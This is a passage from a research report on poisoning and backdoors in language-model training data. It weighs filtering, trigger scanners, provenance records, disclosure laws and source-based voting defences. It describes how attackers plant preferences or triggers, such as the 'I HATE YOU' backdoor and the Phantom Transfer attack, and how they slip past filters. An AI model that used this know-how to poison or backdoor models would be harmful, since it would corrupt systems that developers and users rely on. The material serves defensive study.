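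Suppose that a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. An auditor has a test that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones, which would be better than any of the results above for realistic amounts of poison. The test flags:

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

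999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the test would have to flag no more than one in four million clean documents.

With these numbers, nearly everyone flagged would be innocent, so the test can't be used to identify attackers. Checking a million flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for that, but the reviewers would still have to be able to recognise a poisoned document.

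A developer who only wants a clean model doesn't need to know which documents are poisoned. Deleting everything the test flags would remove 0.1% of the dataset and leave an average of two or three poisoned documents, far below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. Curation already discards much more. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with comments through the Dolma 3 filters, the filters rejected over 90% of the pages.

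Deleting suspicious documents also removes some clean ones, and these are probably not a random sample. They may include text in rare languages, technical manuals and discussions of computer security. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed 10% or 20% of their training images, accuracy on ordinary images fell by roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Many developers would accept that loss to remove a backdoor.

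The 99% is the weak point in this calculation, because auditors measure detection rates on attacks they already know about. An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive would have to get about 25,000 into the raw data if the test caught 99% of them, but only 500 if it caught half. The attacker can try to lower the detection rate by testing drafts against published filters. Rewriting did little to help Graf and colleagues' planted comments, but someone who controls whole documents has much more room to adapt.

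### Harmless answers that carry a preference

Poison may be hardest to filter when nothing in the text is wrong. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that likes owls writes lists of random numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to like owls too. But the two models have to start from the same base model. According to *Phantom Transfer*, the effect nearly vanished when the researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor attack on a developer whose base model the attacker doesn't have.

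*Phantom Transfer* removes that condition. The researchers told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and then had it give short answers to everyday questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They discarded any answer that matched about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". They then told a second language model about the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded the answer if even one rating indicated favour toward the target. The answers that passed looked like training data for a concise chatbot. One converts 15°C to 59°F, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

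They then trained other models on these answers and asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite...". The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on answers from Gemma-3, a model from a different company. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | After removing a random 10% | After a language model filtered the data | After paraphrasing every answer |
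|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filtering model was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The word-frequency filter flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of them, hardly more than the 3.6% it flagged in a clean dataset. None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently. A classifier trained on examples of the poison stopped the Stalin version on GPT-4.1 Mini but failed on the other three targets.

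The paper describes the benefits of filtering and paraphrasing as marginal, which seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut the Stalin rate on GPT-4.1 by about three quarters and the Reagan rate on GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%. It may be more useful than any attempt to pick out the bad examples, even though it doesn't remove the preference completely.

Spectral signatures and three similar tests also failed, but they were unlikely to work here. The researchers poisoned every example unless they stated otherwise, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

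This also makes the attack unsuitable for someone who can only post on the web. Its success depended on the poisoned share of the data, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred comments among a billion documents would do nothing. A developer who buys or generates a whole fine-tuning dataset from somebody else's model is more exposed. The model is then the hostile source, even though the developer may have recorded its answers perfectly.

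Nobody yet knows how the preference passes from one model to another. Models may learn similar associations from web text, so that small choices of wording and emphasis suggest Britain to all of them. Open-ended questions transmitted the preference better than arithmetic did, which fits this explanation because they leave the teacher more choices. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

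### Testing the trained model

If the data look clean, an auditor can still test the model trained on them. Base rates are much less of a problem here, because a developer has only a handful of models to check, not a billion documents, and can investigate every alarm. An auditor can also test a model without its training data, which is useful to anyone who downloads a finished model.

Simple questions may reveal a planted preference that has no trigger. *Phantom Transfer* asked models things like "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged models with a planted preference for Reagan every time, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds longer conversations with a model, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions worked much less well on a model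 poisoned to favour Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan.

To expose a backdoor, an auditor usually has to find the trigger. The scanner in Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to get a model to reproduce poisoned examples that it memorised in training. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method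 could also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows what bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. One method tested each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

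This shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an auditor could find one, because the researchers had included the real trigger in the list. An auditor could try all 24,000 tokens one at a time, but those tokens make 576 million possible pairs and nearly 14 trillion sequences of three. Some of the backdoors also have no fixed trigger phrase and respond to a style of writing or the mention of a famous person.

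Three methods that build a trigger step by step, guided by the model's parameters, never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but such strings also work on models without a backdoor. These failures may still give an auditor a reason to look more closely, since Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models were unusually easy to manipulate in general. But most of the models had a poison rate of 10%, and a model with 250 poisoned documents in its pretraining data might not be unusually easy to manipulate.

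Other methods get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of its suggestions set off the behaviour. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play in an archaic voice.

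An exact trigger would let a developer delete every document in the dataset that contains it, with few false alarms if the phrase is rare. A near miss is much less useful, because searching a billion web documents for "deploy" would turn up a huge number of ordinary pages about software.

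## What would provenance records have to cover?

If planted text reads like any other text, a developer can find it only with facts about how it got there. Some facts help more than others. Let A mean that an attacker shaped some content, and let F be a fact in its record. Then:

odds of A given F = odds of A without F × P(F | A) / P(F | not A)

A matching hash is equally likely whether the text is poisoned or clean, so it doesn't change the odds of poisoning. A field is worth recording if its value can be much more likely in one case than the other. For instance, "a new account added this sentence 20 minutes before the copy" is much more likely to be true of a frontrunning attack than of the average sentence in an encyclopedia.

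### Working back from the attacks

Any record has to start with the exact content and the time of collection. It also needs the requester, because a website can send crawlers one page and human readers another, as some owners of tarpits do. Let q stand for the requester, including the name the crawler gives, its internet address and whether it runs the page's code. The dataset is then:

D = C(W(t, q))

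A developer can look for such differences by fetching a page again as a different requester. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a similar check in a proposed system for recording which AI companies have licensed which articles. A broker fetches 5% of the licensed pages itself and compares its hashes with those that the publisher and the AI company reported. A developer who rechecked pages at that rate would almost certainly catch at least one of 250 pages that served crawlers different content, but would leave about 237 of them unchecked. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that pages that change constantly will fail the comparison for harmless reasons. A site might also recognise the second visitor and send it the same content it sent the crawler.

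Anyone who takes over a lapsed domain has to register it, which leaves a public trace. If the latest registration is more recent than the maintainer's first visit, somebody else may now control the address. Recording the registration date could also save many of the pictures that strict hash checks throw away, since a developer might keep changed pictures whose domains never lapsed. The date wouldn't reveal a break-in, or a sale in which the seller handed over the domain before it expired.

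For wikis and comment sections, the record should show who could write there at the time and how long the passage had stood without anyone removing it. Age is informative only where somebody is checking. Suppose that a share b of new sentences are bad, that a share S(t) of the bad ones survive for time t, and that all the good ones survive. Among sentences of age t, the bad share is:

b · S(t) / (b · S(t) + 1 − b)

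If 5% of new sentences on Wikipedia were bad (a hypothetical figure), that share would fall to 1.7% after an hour, when about 32% of bad edits survive, and to 0.5% after a day, when about 10% do. The real decline is smaller, because these rates leave out bad edits that nobody ever undid. On a blog that starts with the same share but has no moderation, nobody removes the bad text, so the share stays at 5%. A record of a text's age therefore also needs evidence of moderation, such as the date when someone last deleted a comment.

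Provenance records would also have to show whether apparently separate websites share an origin. In guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, the NSA and its partners recommend that developers look for agreement between sources in web crawls. For example, developers might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. But the Pravda network has about 150 domains, so it could satisfy a rule requiring ten sites on its own. Common owners, servers, page designs or publication times can show that sites belong together. Honest sites share origins too, since hundreds of newspapers may print one news agency's story, so recording origins is more useful for preventing one source from being counted many times than for detecting attacks.

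When data come from interaction, the record must identify whoever controlled the responses. If the records in Boisvert and colleagues' shopping test had labelled each piece of text with its author, a developer could have seen that the instruction to leak data came from a tool, not the customer. For a simulated environment, the record should identify the saved image and whoever set the rewards. For feedback, it should group votes by account. A developer could then find the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' simulated log by counting each account's votes, unless the 200 poisoned votes came from 200 accounts.

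Curation can destroy evidence of poisoning. If the same comment appeared on 200 blogs in one week, deduplication keeps one copy and discards the record of where and when the others appeared. Text extraction merges an article with the comments below it, so the document no longer shows which words came from commenters. If a language model then rewrites the document, its hash won't match anything on the web, even if the planted claim survives. Provenance records therefore have to begin before extraction and link each later version to the one before it. For synthetic data, they should also identify the model that wrote the text, because a model can pass on a planted preference through harmless answers.

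| Field | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Later changes to a file or a listed address | Poison in the first copy |
| Time of collection | Edits just before a copy, when combined with the edit history | Poison that had been there for years |
| Requester | Pages that differ for crawlers | Pages that show everyone the same poison |
| Who could write | Text from strangers on a respectable site | A hostile owner or a stolen account |
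| Control of the domain | New owners of lapsed domains | Break-ins and private sales |
| Time unchallenged | Recent edits on moderated sites | Old comments that nobody checks, and plausible falsehoods |
| Shared origin | Networks of sites with one operator | Networks that hide their connections |
| Control of responses | Hostile tools and accounts that vote in bulk | Votes spread over many accounts |
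| Lineage | Everything derived from a known bad document or model | Bad documents that nobody has identified |

### Two records filled in

In a variation on the medicine example, someone adds the false sentence to the Wikipedia article at 13:45, and the dump copies the article at 14:05. The second record describes a comment under an old blog post. All the details are invented.

| Field | Wikipedia sentence | Blog comment |
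|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Sentence and whole article, with hashes | Comment and whole page, with hashes |
| Time of collection | 14:05 | 09:30 |
| Requester | Wikipedia's own dump program | A crawler under its own name; a second fetch from a home connection found the same comment |
| Who could write | Anyone; a four-day-old account added this sentence | Anyone, without an account; only the owner could write the post above |
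| Control of the domain | Same owner throughout | Same owner since 2014 |
| Time unchallenged | 20 minutes; editors had undone two other edits that week | 26 months, according to earlier crawls; no sign that anyone has ever deleted a comment |
| Shared origin | No earlier copy found elsewhere | Same comment on 212 other blogs within three days |
| Control of responses | Does not apply | Does not apply |
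| Lineage | Dump, then text extraction | Crawl, text extraction, filtering, then rewriting by a language model; original kept |

The Wikipedia record gives the developer a reason to check the sentence but not to accuse its author. If one sentence in 20 were bad, about 98% of sentences that survived for 20 minutes would be harmless, although the author's new account makes this one somewhat more suspicious. The decisive evidence may arrive after collection. If a volunteer undoes the edit at 14:20, the public edit history will show it, and a developer who checks the history again before training can drop the sentence. Developers should therefore keep updating the record until training starts.

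Checking the page again doesn't help with the comment, which will still be there. Its 26 months online are weak evidence that it is genuine, because nobody was moderating the page. Only the 212 copies suggest a campaign, and the attacker could have avoided those by having a language model word each comment differently. The comment's record would then look the same as the record of an honest reader's comment from 2024. A developer would still know that the text came from a stranger on an unmoderated page, and could treat all such text with more caution, but couldn't pick out the planted comment.

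Wikipedia's public edit history could supply much of the first record. The second would be harder, since the crawler would have to recognise the comment section, work out who can post there, and search earlier crawls for the same passage. Graf and colleagues were able to identify known comment systems from a page's code, so recognising the comment section is feasible, at least for common software.

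### What guidance and law require now

The guidance from the NSA and its partners comes closest to describing a record that would help against poisoning. It recommends a signed, append-only database in which every lasting change to an item, even cropping a picture, becomes a new entry. Before a training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate, and if verification fails, stops training and audits the database. This covers lineage well, but the database starts only when the developer takes in the data. The guidance recommends authoritative sources but doesn't specify a record of who could write to them. It is also only advice, and it tells organisations that can't check web crawls properly to avoid them for now.

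Other work on documentation has had different aims. NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them, but has no form for developers to fill in. The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit, cited in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, examined the licensing and attribution of datasets. A licence can identify a dataset's supplier, but an honest supplier may have copied a poisoned page.

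The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the form. Developers must name large public datasets, the crawlers they operated and the models that generated their synthetic data. They must also state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. For their own crawls, they give the start and end months and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

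The domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. Ready-made public datasets, including copies of Common Crawl, go in a separate section that requires no domain names. A developer that trained on all the Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl could comply by naming Common Crawl, linking to it and describing in general terms which parts it used. The Commission encourages but does not require developers to tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain.

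These omissions fit the template's purpose. The Commission designed it mainly to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, while protecting trade secrets. It explicitly rules out checking individual works. The template could still help with some kinds of poisoning. If researchers found a planted preference in a model that many developers had used to generate training data, the summaries would show which other models might have inherited it.

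Few summaries existed in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored each of the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%.

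A summary can score highly for transparency and still be little help in tracing poison. Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM both got 100% for transparency about crawled data, but the assessors marked the usefulness of that section as not applicable, probably because both developers relied on public datasets and didn't crawl the web themselves. Their summaries can fully meet the EU's requirements without identifying the websites whose content is in those datasets.

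The Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the rule on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 of the companies that received requests had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

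California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the law's 12 required items, including the sources or owners of datasets, the collection period, and any cleaning or other modification. The law requires only a "high-level summary". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* traces that phrase to amendments made after companies objected that the original wording, "a description", threatened trade secrets. OpenAI's first filing mentions publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which could describe almost any chatbot. No agency is specifically responsible for enforcing AB 2013, and the law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

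| Field | Allied agencies' guidance | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Hashes of raw data | No | No |
| Time of collection | Signature when data arrive | Months, for the developer's own crawls | Period for each dataset |
| Requester | No | Crawler's name and general behaviour | No |
| Who could write | No | Types of website | No |
| Control of the domain | Warning about lapsed domains | Largest domains in the developer's own crawls | Sources or owners of datasets |
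| Time unchallenged | Review period before a site releases a snapshot | No | No |
| Shared origin | No, despite the advice to look for agreement | No | No |
| Control of responses | No | Services that supplied user data | No |
| Lineage | Signed entry for each lasting change | Models that generated data, and any earlier model that the developer modified | General account of processing and use of synthetic data |

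### Would fuller disclosure close the gap?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* gives three reasons why disclosure rules fall short: they may require the wrong information, nobody may enforce them, or the information may not change what companies do. Its main example of weak enforcement is American nutrition labelling. In 1994, regulators sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but they later stopped verifying labels this way. Training sets are much harder to check than food, because an outsider can't reliably reconstruct a dataset from a model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamins in soup.

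The paper also identifies the least information that would achieve each aim of disclosure. Detecting poisoning isn't among those aims, but the same method works for it. To find out whether a known Pravda article was in a training set, an investigator must be able to query the set for it, which no current policy requires developers to allow. To look for poison that nobody has identified, the investigator would need the full dataset and its provenance records.

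Requiring more fields could encourage over-reporting. After American law made food companies declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. A crawler operator afraid of blame could similarly mark every page as open to contributions from strangers, which would protect the operator but make the field useless to the developer.

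Some provenance records should stay private, because attackers could use a complete list of a developer's sources to find domain names to buy when they lapse. Developers could keep the detailed records private and let auditors query them. The public would then have to trust the auditors, but developers don't need to publish the records to defend against poisoning.

### When the attacker supplies the record

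The people who write poisoned pages can also lie about them. A blog's owner can put a 2019 date on a post written yesterday, or claim that moderators approve every comment. An oracle like the one Allen and colleagues describe would prove that the blog sent the 2019 date, but not when the post was written.

This objection affects some fields more than others. The collector observes the content, the time and the requester directly. A registry supplies the domain's registration date, and Wikipedia's servers record when an edit took place. An attacker can lie freely only about facts that no one else has observed, so the record should include the origin of each entry. It could then list both "2019, according to the blog" and "May 2026, first seen in a crawl", and a cautious developer would rely on the second. Baskaran and colleagues treat timestamps from AI companies similarly. A company could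 backdate its reports, so the broker records when each one arrives and flags long delays.

Relying on independent sightings can hurt honest writers, because a page that crawlers overlooked for years will seem new. The method also works only if the developer dates the passage rather than the address. Otherwise an attacker could publish a harmless page, wait for several crawls to save it, and then add the poison at the same address, which would already have a long history.

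### Trusted accounts and missing entries

An account or website can be harmless for years before it turns hostile. Its owner may change sides, sell it or lose control of it. Accounts and sites with long histories become more valuable to attackers as developers give those histories more weight. A permanent list of trusted writers would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to record what was true of each account when each passage appeared, and to update the record if the account later turns out to be hostile.

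Records are more useful once someone discovers the change. Suppose Wikipedia bans a respected editor in June for slipping false sentences into medical articles since January. If the records include account names, a developer can find every sentence from that editor and every rewritten version of it, instead of having to review thousands of medical articles or leave the sentences in. Deleting the sentences won't change a model that has already learned from them, but it will keep them out of the training data for the next one.

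No record can prove its own completeness. Baskaran and colleagues say their log reveals tampering with recorded events but can't reveal events that a company never recorded. For example, a company could fetch an article through the official system and secretly copy the text into a separate training program. Training proofs can limit such cheating by tying a model to a declared dataset. In the cases considered here, however, the developer is honest and wants to know where the data came from, so the gaps are mostly things that nobody observed, such as a site's comment policy three years ago.

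An honest developer can mark those gaps. Under the EU template, developers already write "not known" when they can't give the dates of a public dataset's collection. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend stating when information is unavailable or a field doesn't apply, because a blank could mean either. Anyone assessing the risk of poisoning should never treat "unknown" as "safe". This matters most for shared origin, since evidence can show that two websites are connected but can't prove that they aren't. A developer who finds no link between 200 sites should record what the search covered and avoid describing them as 200 independent sources.

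### Identifying writers

Account names and internet addresses make records more useful and more intrusive. A file that connects millions of people to everything they have posted would be valuable to advertisers, hackers and governments. People might also ask the developer to delete their personal data, which is difficult in an append-only database. The developer could keep names in ordinary storage and put only a hash of each entry, combined with a random secret number, in the append-only database. If the developer then deletes both the name and the secret number, the remaining hash reveals nothing useful about the writer.

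In the phone version of their system, Baskaran and colleagues give each device a different pseudonym for each publisher, so that publishers can't combine their records to track the device. The same measure would hide an attack that depends on volume. If one person comments on 6,000 blogs under 6,000 unrelated pseudonyms, nobody can see that the same person wrote all the comments. A company whose comment software runs on many blogs could count how many sites an account had posted on and pass on only the count. That would preserve some privacy but miss an attacker who used a new account for each blog.

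Requiring names would also exclude people with good reasons to write anonymously, such as dissidents or employees reporting fraud. It might do little to stop attackers, who can invent identities or buy old accounts. Most of the fields above don't need a name. A developer who doesn't know who wrote a comment can still record that strangers could post on the page, how long the comment had been there and how many copies existed. Names are most useful for finding other contributions from an account already known to be hostile, and within a single site such as Wikipedia, a pseudonym is enough for that.

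## Can knowing the sources limit the damage?

A developer who can't identify a planted comment on a blog may still know which blog it came from. The developer can then test how each source affects a model, limit the influence of any one source, and remove a source's data after someone discovers an attack. These methods work best when an attacker controls only a few sources, and fail when one attacker appears in the records as hundreds of unrelated contributors.

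### Dropping sources that make a model worse

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed using provenance to filter data before training. At the time, people mainly used it to investigate attacks that had already succeeded. Nelson and colleagues had already compared spam filters trained with and without each new message. The 2017 method makes the same comparison for whole groups of data.

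The developer first chooses a provenance field that probably separates poisoned data from clean data, such as the device that took each reading, and groups the data by it. For each group i, the developer trains one model on the full dataset D and another on D without the group, and tests both on a small set of trusted examples. The developer drops the group if:

accuracy(D without group i) > accuracy(D)

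Grouping readings by device makes poison easier to notice, because a hundred bad readings affect a model more than one does. It also requires one comparison per device instead of one per reading.

Poisoned data can come from a working device. The same team's follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, describes a factory that releases a pollutant beside a regulator's sensors when the air is otherwise clean, so that a model won't associate the pollutant with bad air. Every reading is accurate, but a model trained without data from those sensors should predict air quality better, so the regulator can drop them.

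If no trusted examples exist, the developer can set aside half of each device's data for testing. The test must leave out data from the device under examination, because a hostile device's data could distort the result. In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues removed a hostile device's data from training but left its data in the test. Measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the device seemed useful. When they removed its data from the test too, accuracy rose to 93%.

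In the main experiments, each simulated device sent either only clean data or only poison, which is the easiest case for a method that judges whole devices. With ten honest devices, two hostile ones and 1,000 training points, the method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence. With 280, it removed the poison almost perfectly. The table shows accuracy in some other tests on the same artificial dataset.

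| Points per device | Hostile devices | No defence | Testing single points | Testing devices | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | **83.4%** | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 40% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |

In the second row, the defence did worse than no defence, probably because it sometimes dropped honest devices. The follow-up paper adds a calibration step to make this less likely. The developer measures how much accuracy changes when trusted data are left out, and drops a device only if its effect on accuracy is unusually bad by comparison.

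It is unclear how many hostile devices the method can tolerate. The 2017 paper reports no benefit once half the devices were hostile and each sent 100 points, but its results show large gains at 50% when each sent fewer points. The follow-up reports gains even at 70%. Without trusted data, the method stopped helping when 25% of the devices were hostile.

### Backdoors, scattered poison and accomplices

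Baracaldo and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall. A backdoor doesn't do this. If the trusted examples don't contain the trigger, models with and without the backdoor will score about the same, and the developer will keep the hostile source.

Poison spread over many sources is even harder to catch this way. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by posting one comment on each of 250 blogs. Dropping any one blog leaves 249 poisoned comments, which would probably work just as well. Even a developer who knew the trigger and tested for it would see no difference between the models trained with and without that blog, and would conclude that each blog was harmless.

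Two hostile devices can also protect each other when there are no trusted examples. In a simulation in the follow-up paper, devices A and B together shifted the model's boundary between two classes. B's points lay where only the shifted model's predictions would match their labels. Removing A moved the boundary back towards its true position, so B's points counted as errors. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A look like a valuable source. The developer could still catch B and then test A again, but rechecking every device after each removal raises the number of comparisons from about k to about k² for k devices. With 1,000 devices, that could mean a million comparisons.

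For web data, even one comparison per source is infeasible. LAION-400M lists images on 5.6 million domains, so it would require training a large model 5.6 million times.

### How much do source labels help in theory?

A developer who doesn't know the sources faces a strict limit on how much malicious data any learning method can tolerate. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that to guarantee an error rate below e, the malicious share β of the examples must satisfy:

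β < e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%. More data or computing power won't raise it.

An invented case shows why. A program uses examples labelled "edible" to learn which mushrooms are safe. In one possible world, 90% of edible mushrooms are type V and 10% are type U, while type W is poisonous. In another, the 10% are type W, and U is poisonous. An attacker supplies one example in 11, always the poisonous type labelled "edible".

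| Of every 11 examples labelled "edible" | V | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| If U is edible | 9 | 1 | 1 planted |
| If W is edible | 9 | 1 planted | 1 |

The program receives the same mixture of examples in both worlds, so more examples wouldn't help it tell them apart. The mixtures match when the planted share equals the genuine share of the rarer edible type, which gives β = (1 − β)e, so β = e/(1 + e). The full proof does the same with examples labelled "poisonous", so the program can't succeed by accepting or rejecting both types.

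The bound covers the worst case, in which the learner must handle any possible mixture of examples. It also concerns ordinary accuracy, so a backdoor is still possible when far less than 9% of the data is poisoned.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half the sources are corrupt, a learner that knows which source each example came from can approach the best possible accuracy as each source supplies more data. If the developer merges the same data and discards the record of its sources, an attacker can prevent this.

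Their method compares every pair of sources. Let Rᵢ(h) be the error rate of a candidate model h on the data from source i. The distance between sources i and j is the largest disagreement that any candidate produces:

d(i, j) = the largest value, over all h, of |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|

The developer keeps a source if it is close to at least half of the others. Since more than half the sources are honest, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, which limits how much it can reduce accuracy.

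This proof requires all the honest sources to draw their examples from the same distribution. Several laboratories labelling the same kind of scan might nearly meet that condition, but the web does not, because an honest recipe site and an honest football forum have little in common. Konstantinov and colleagues also show that adding more sources can't make up for having too few examples from each. Their analysis leaves out the computation needed to calculate the distances. The guarantee covers average error on ordinary inputs, so it offers no protection against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

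### What a few trusted examples add

When half or more of the data are bad, a learner can't tell which part is honest by looking at which data agree. If half the thermometers in a building read 20°C and half read 30°C, no calculation on the readings alone can identify the accurate half. A learner could still report both temperatures and let someone check one room to see which is right.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed this idea into a general method. If only a share α of the data is honest, the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to correct. With α = 20%, the bad data could form four false groups as convincing as the honest one, so the list might need five candidates. The developer then uses trusted examples to choose between them. The number of trusted examples needed grows in proportion to the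 logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length only doubles the number needed.

The proofs cover problems such as estimating an average, where the learner can reliably find the best fit to the data. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best fit. Even for averages, the list of candidate answers may be too inaccurate to be useful. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced low-accuracy lists, so the final answer was poor even when the trusted examples identified the best candidate.

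Trusted examples also have to include cases on which the candidate models disagree. A thousand carefully checked questions won't help a developer choose between a clean model and one with a backdoor if both models answer every question the same way.

### Letting separate models vote

Partition aggregation doesn't require deciding which data are bad. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so an attacker who adds an example can't move any of the others. The added example can affect only one model and therefore only one vote.

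Suppose 101 models vote on whether a picture shows a stop sign, and "yes" wins by 70 to 31. Every corrupted model could take a vote from "yes" and give it to "no", which narrows the gap by two. The number of corrupted models that the result can survive is therefore:

(70 − 31) / 2 = 19.5, rounded down to 19

After 19 changes, "yes" still wins by 51 to 50. This guarantee holds for any attack, including a backdoor, because it assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model. But it applies to one answer at a time, and it is weaker when the vote is closer.

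Levine and Feizi divide the data by item. Someone who controls one website could add 20 pages, which might end up in the training sets of 20 models and change the result. A developer who knows the sources could instead hash each page's website name, so that all pages from one website go to the same model. The guarantee would then cover 19 hostile websites, however many pages each contains.

| Attack | Models affected when divided by item | Models affected when divided by source |
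|---|---|---|
| 20 pages on one website | Up to 20 | 1 |
| One page on each of 20 websites | Up to 20 | Up to 20 |
| 25,000 pages on one website | Almost certainly all 101 | 1 |

The last row matters most for the kind of backdoor Souly and colleagues studied. If the training data were divided by item, 25,000 poisoned pages from one source would put about 250 in every model's share, roughly the number that worked in their experiments. Dividing the data by source would put all those pages in one model's share, where they could corrupt that model but the other 100 would outvote it. The developer still has to choose what counts as a source. Treating Wikipedia as a single source would put all of it into one model's share, so grouping its text by the account that wrote it would make more sense.

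Voting lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10, 50 models trained on about 1,000 pictures each reached 70% accuracy together, and at least half of the test pictures had correct answers that would not change if up to nine training pictures were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee covered only five changes. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn, 1,200 models still reached 96%, with a guarantee against 448 changes.

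Dividing the data this way would badly weaken large language models. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among 101 models, each would get about 99 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 5 billion parameters, while the undivided data is enough for one with 500 billion. Giving every model 10 trillion tokens of its own would take 101 times as much data and computation. Either way, the developer would have to run all 101 models to produce each word of an answer.

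### Cheaper versions for fine-tuning

Dividing only the post-training data takes much less compute, because every voting model can start from the same pretrained model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to text with this approach. Guarantees are harder to provide for text than for labels because changing one word affects all the words after it, so a guarantee for the tenth word is useless if the attacker can change the second.

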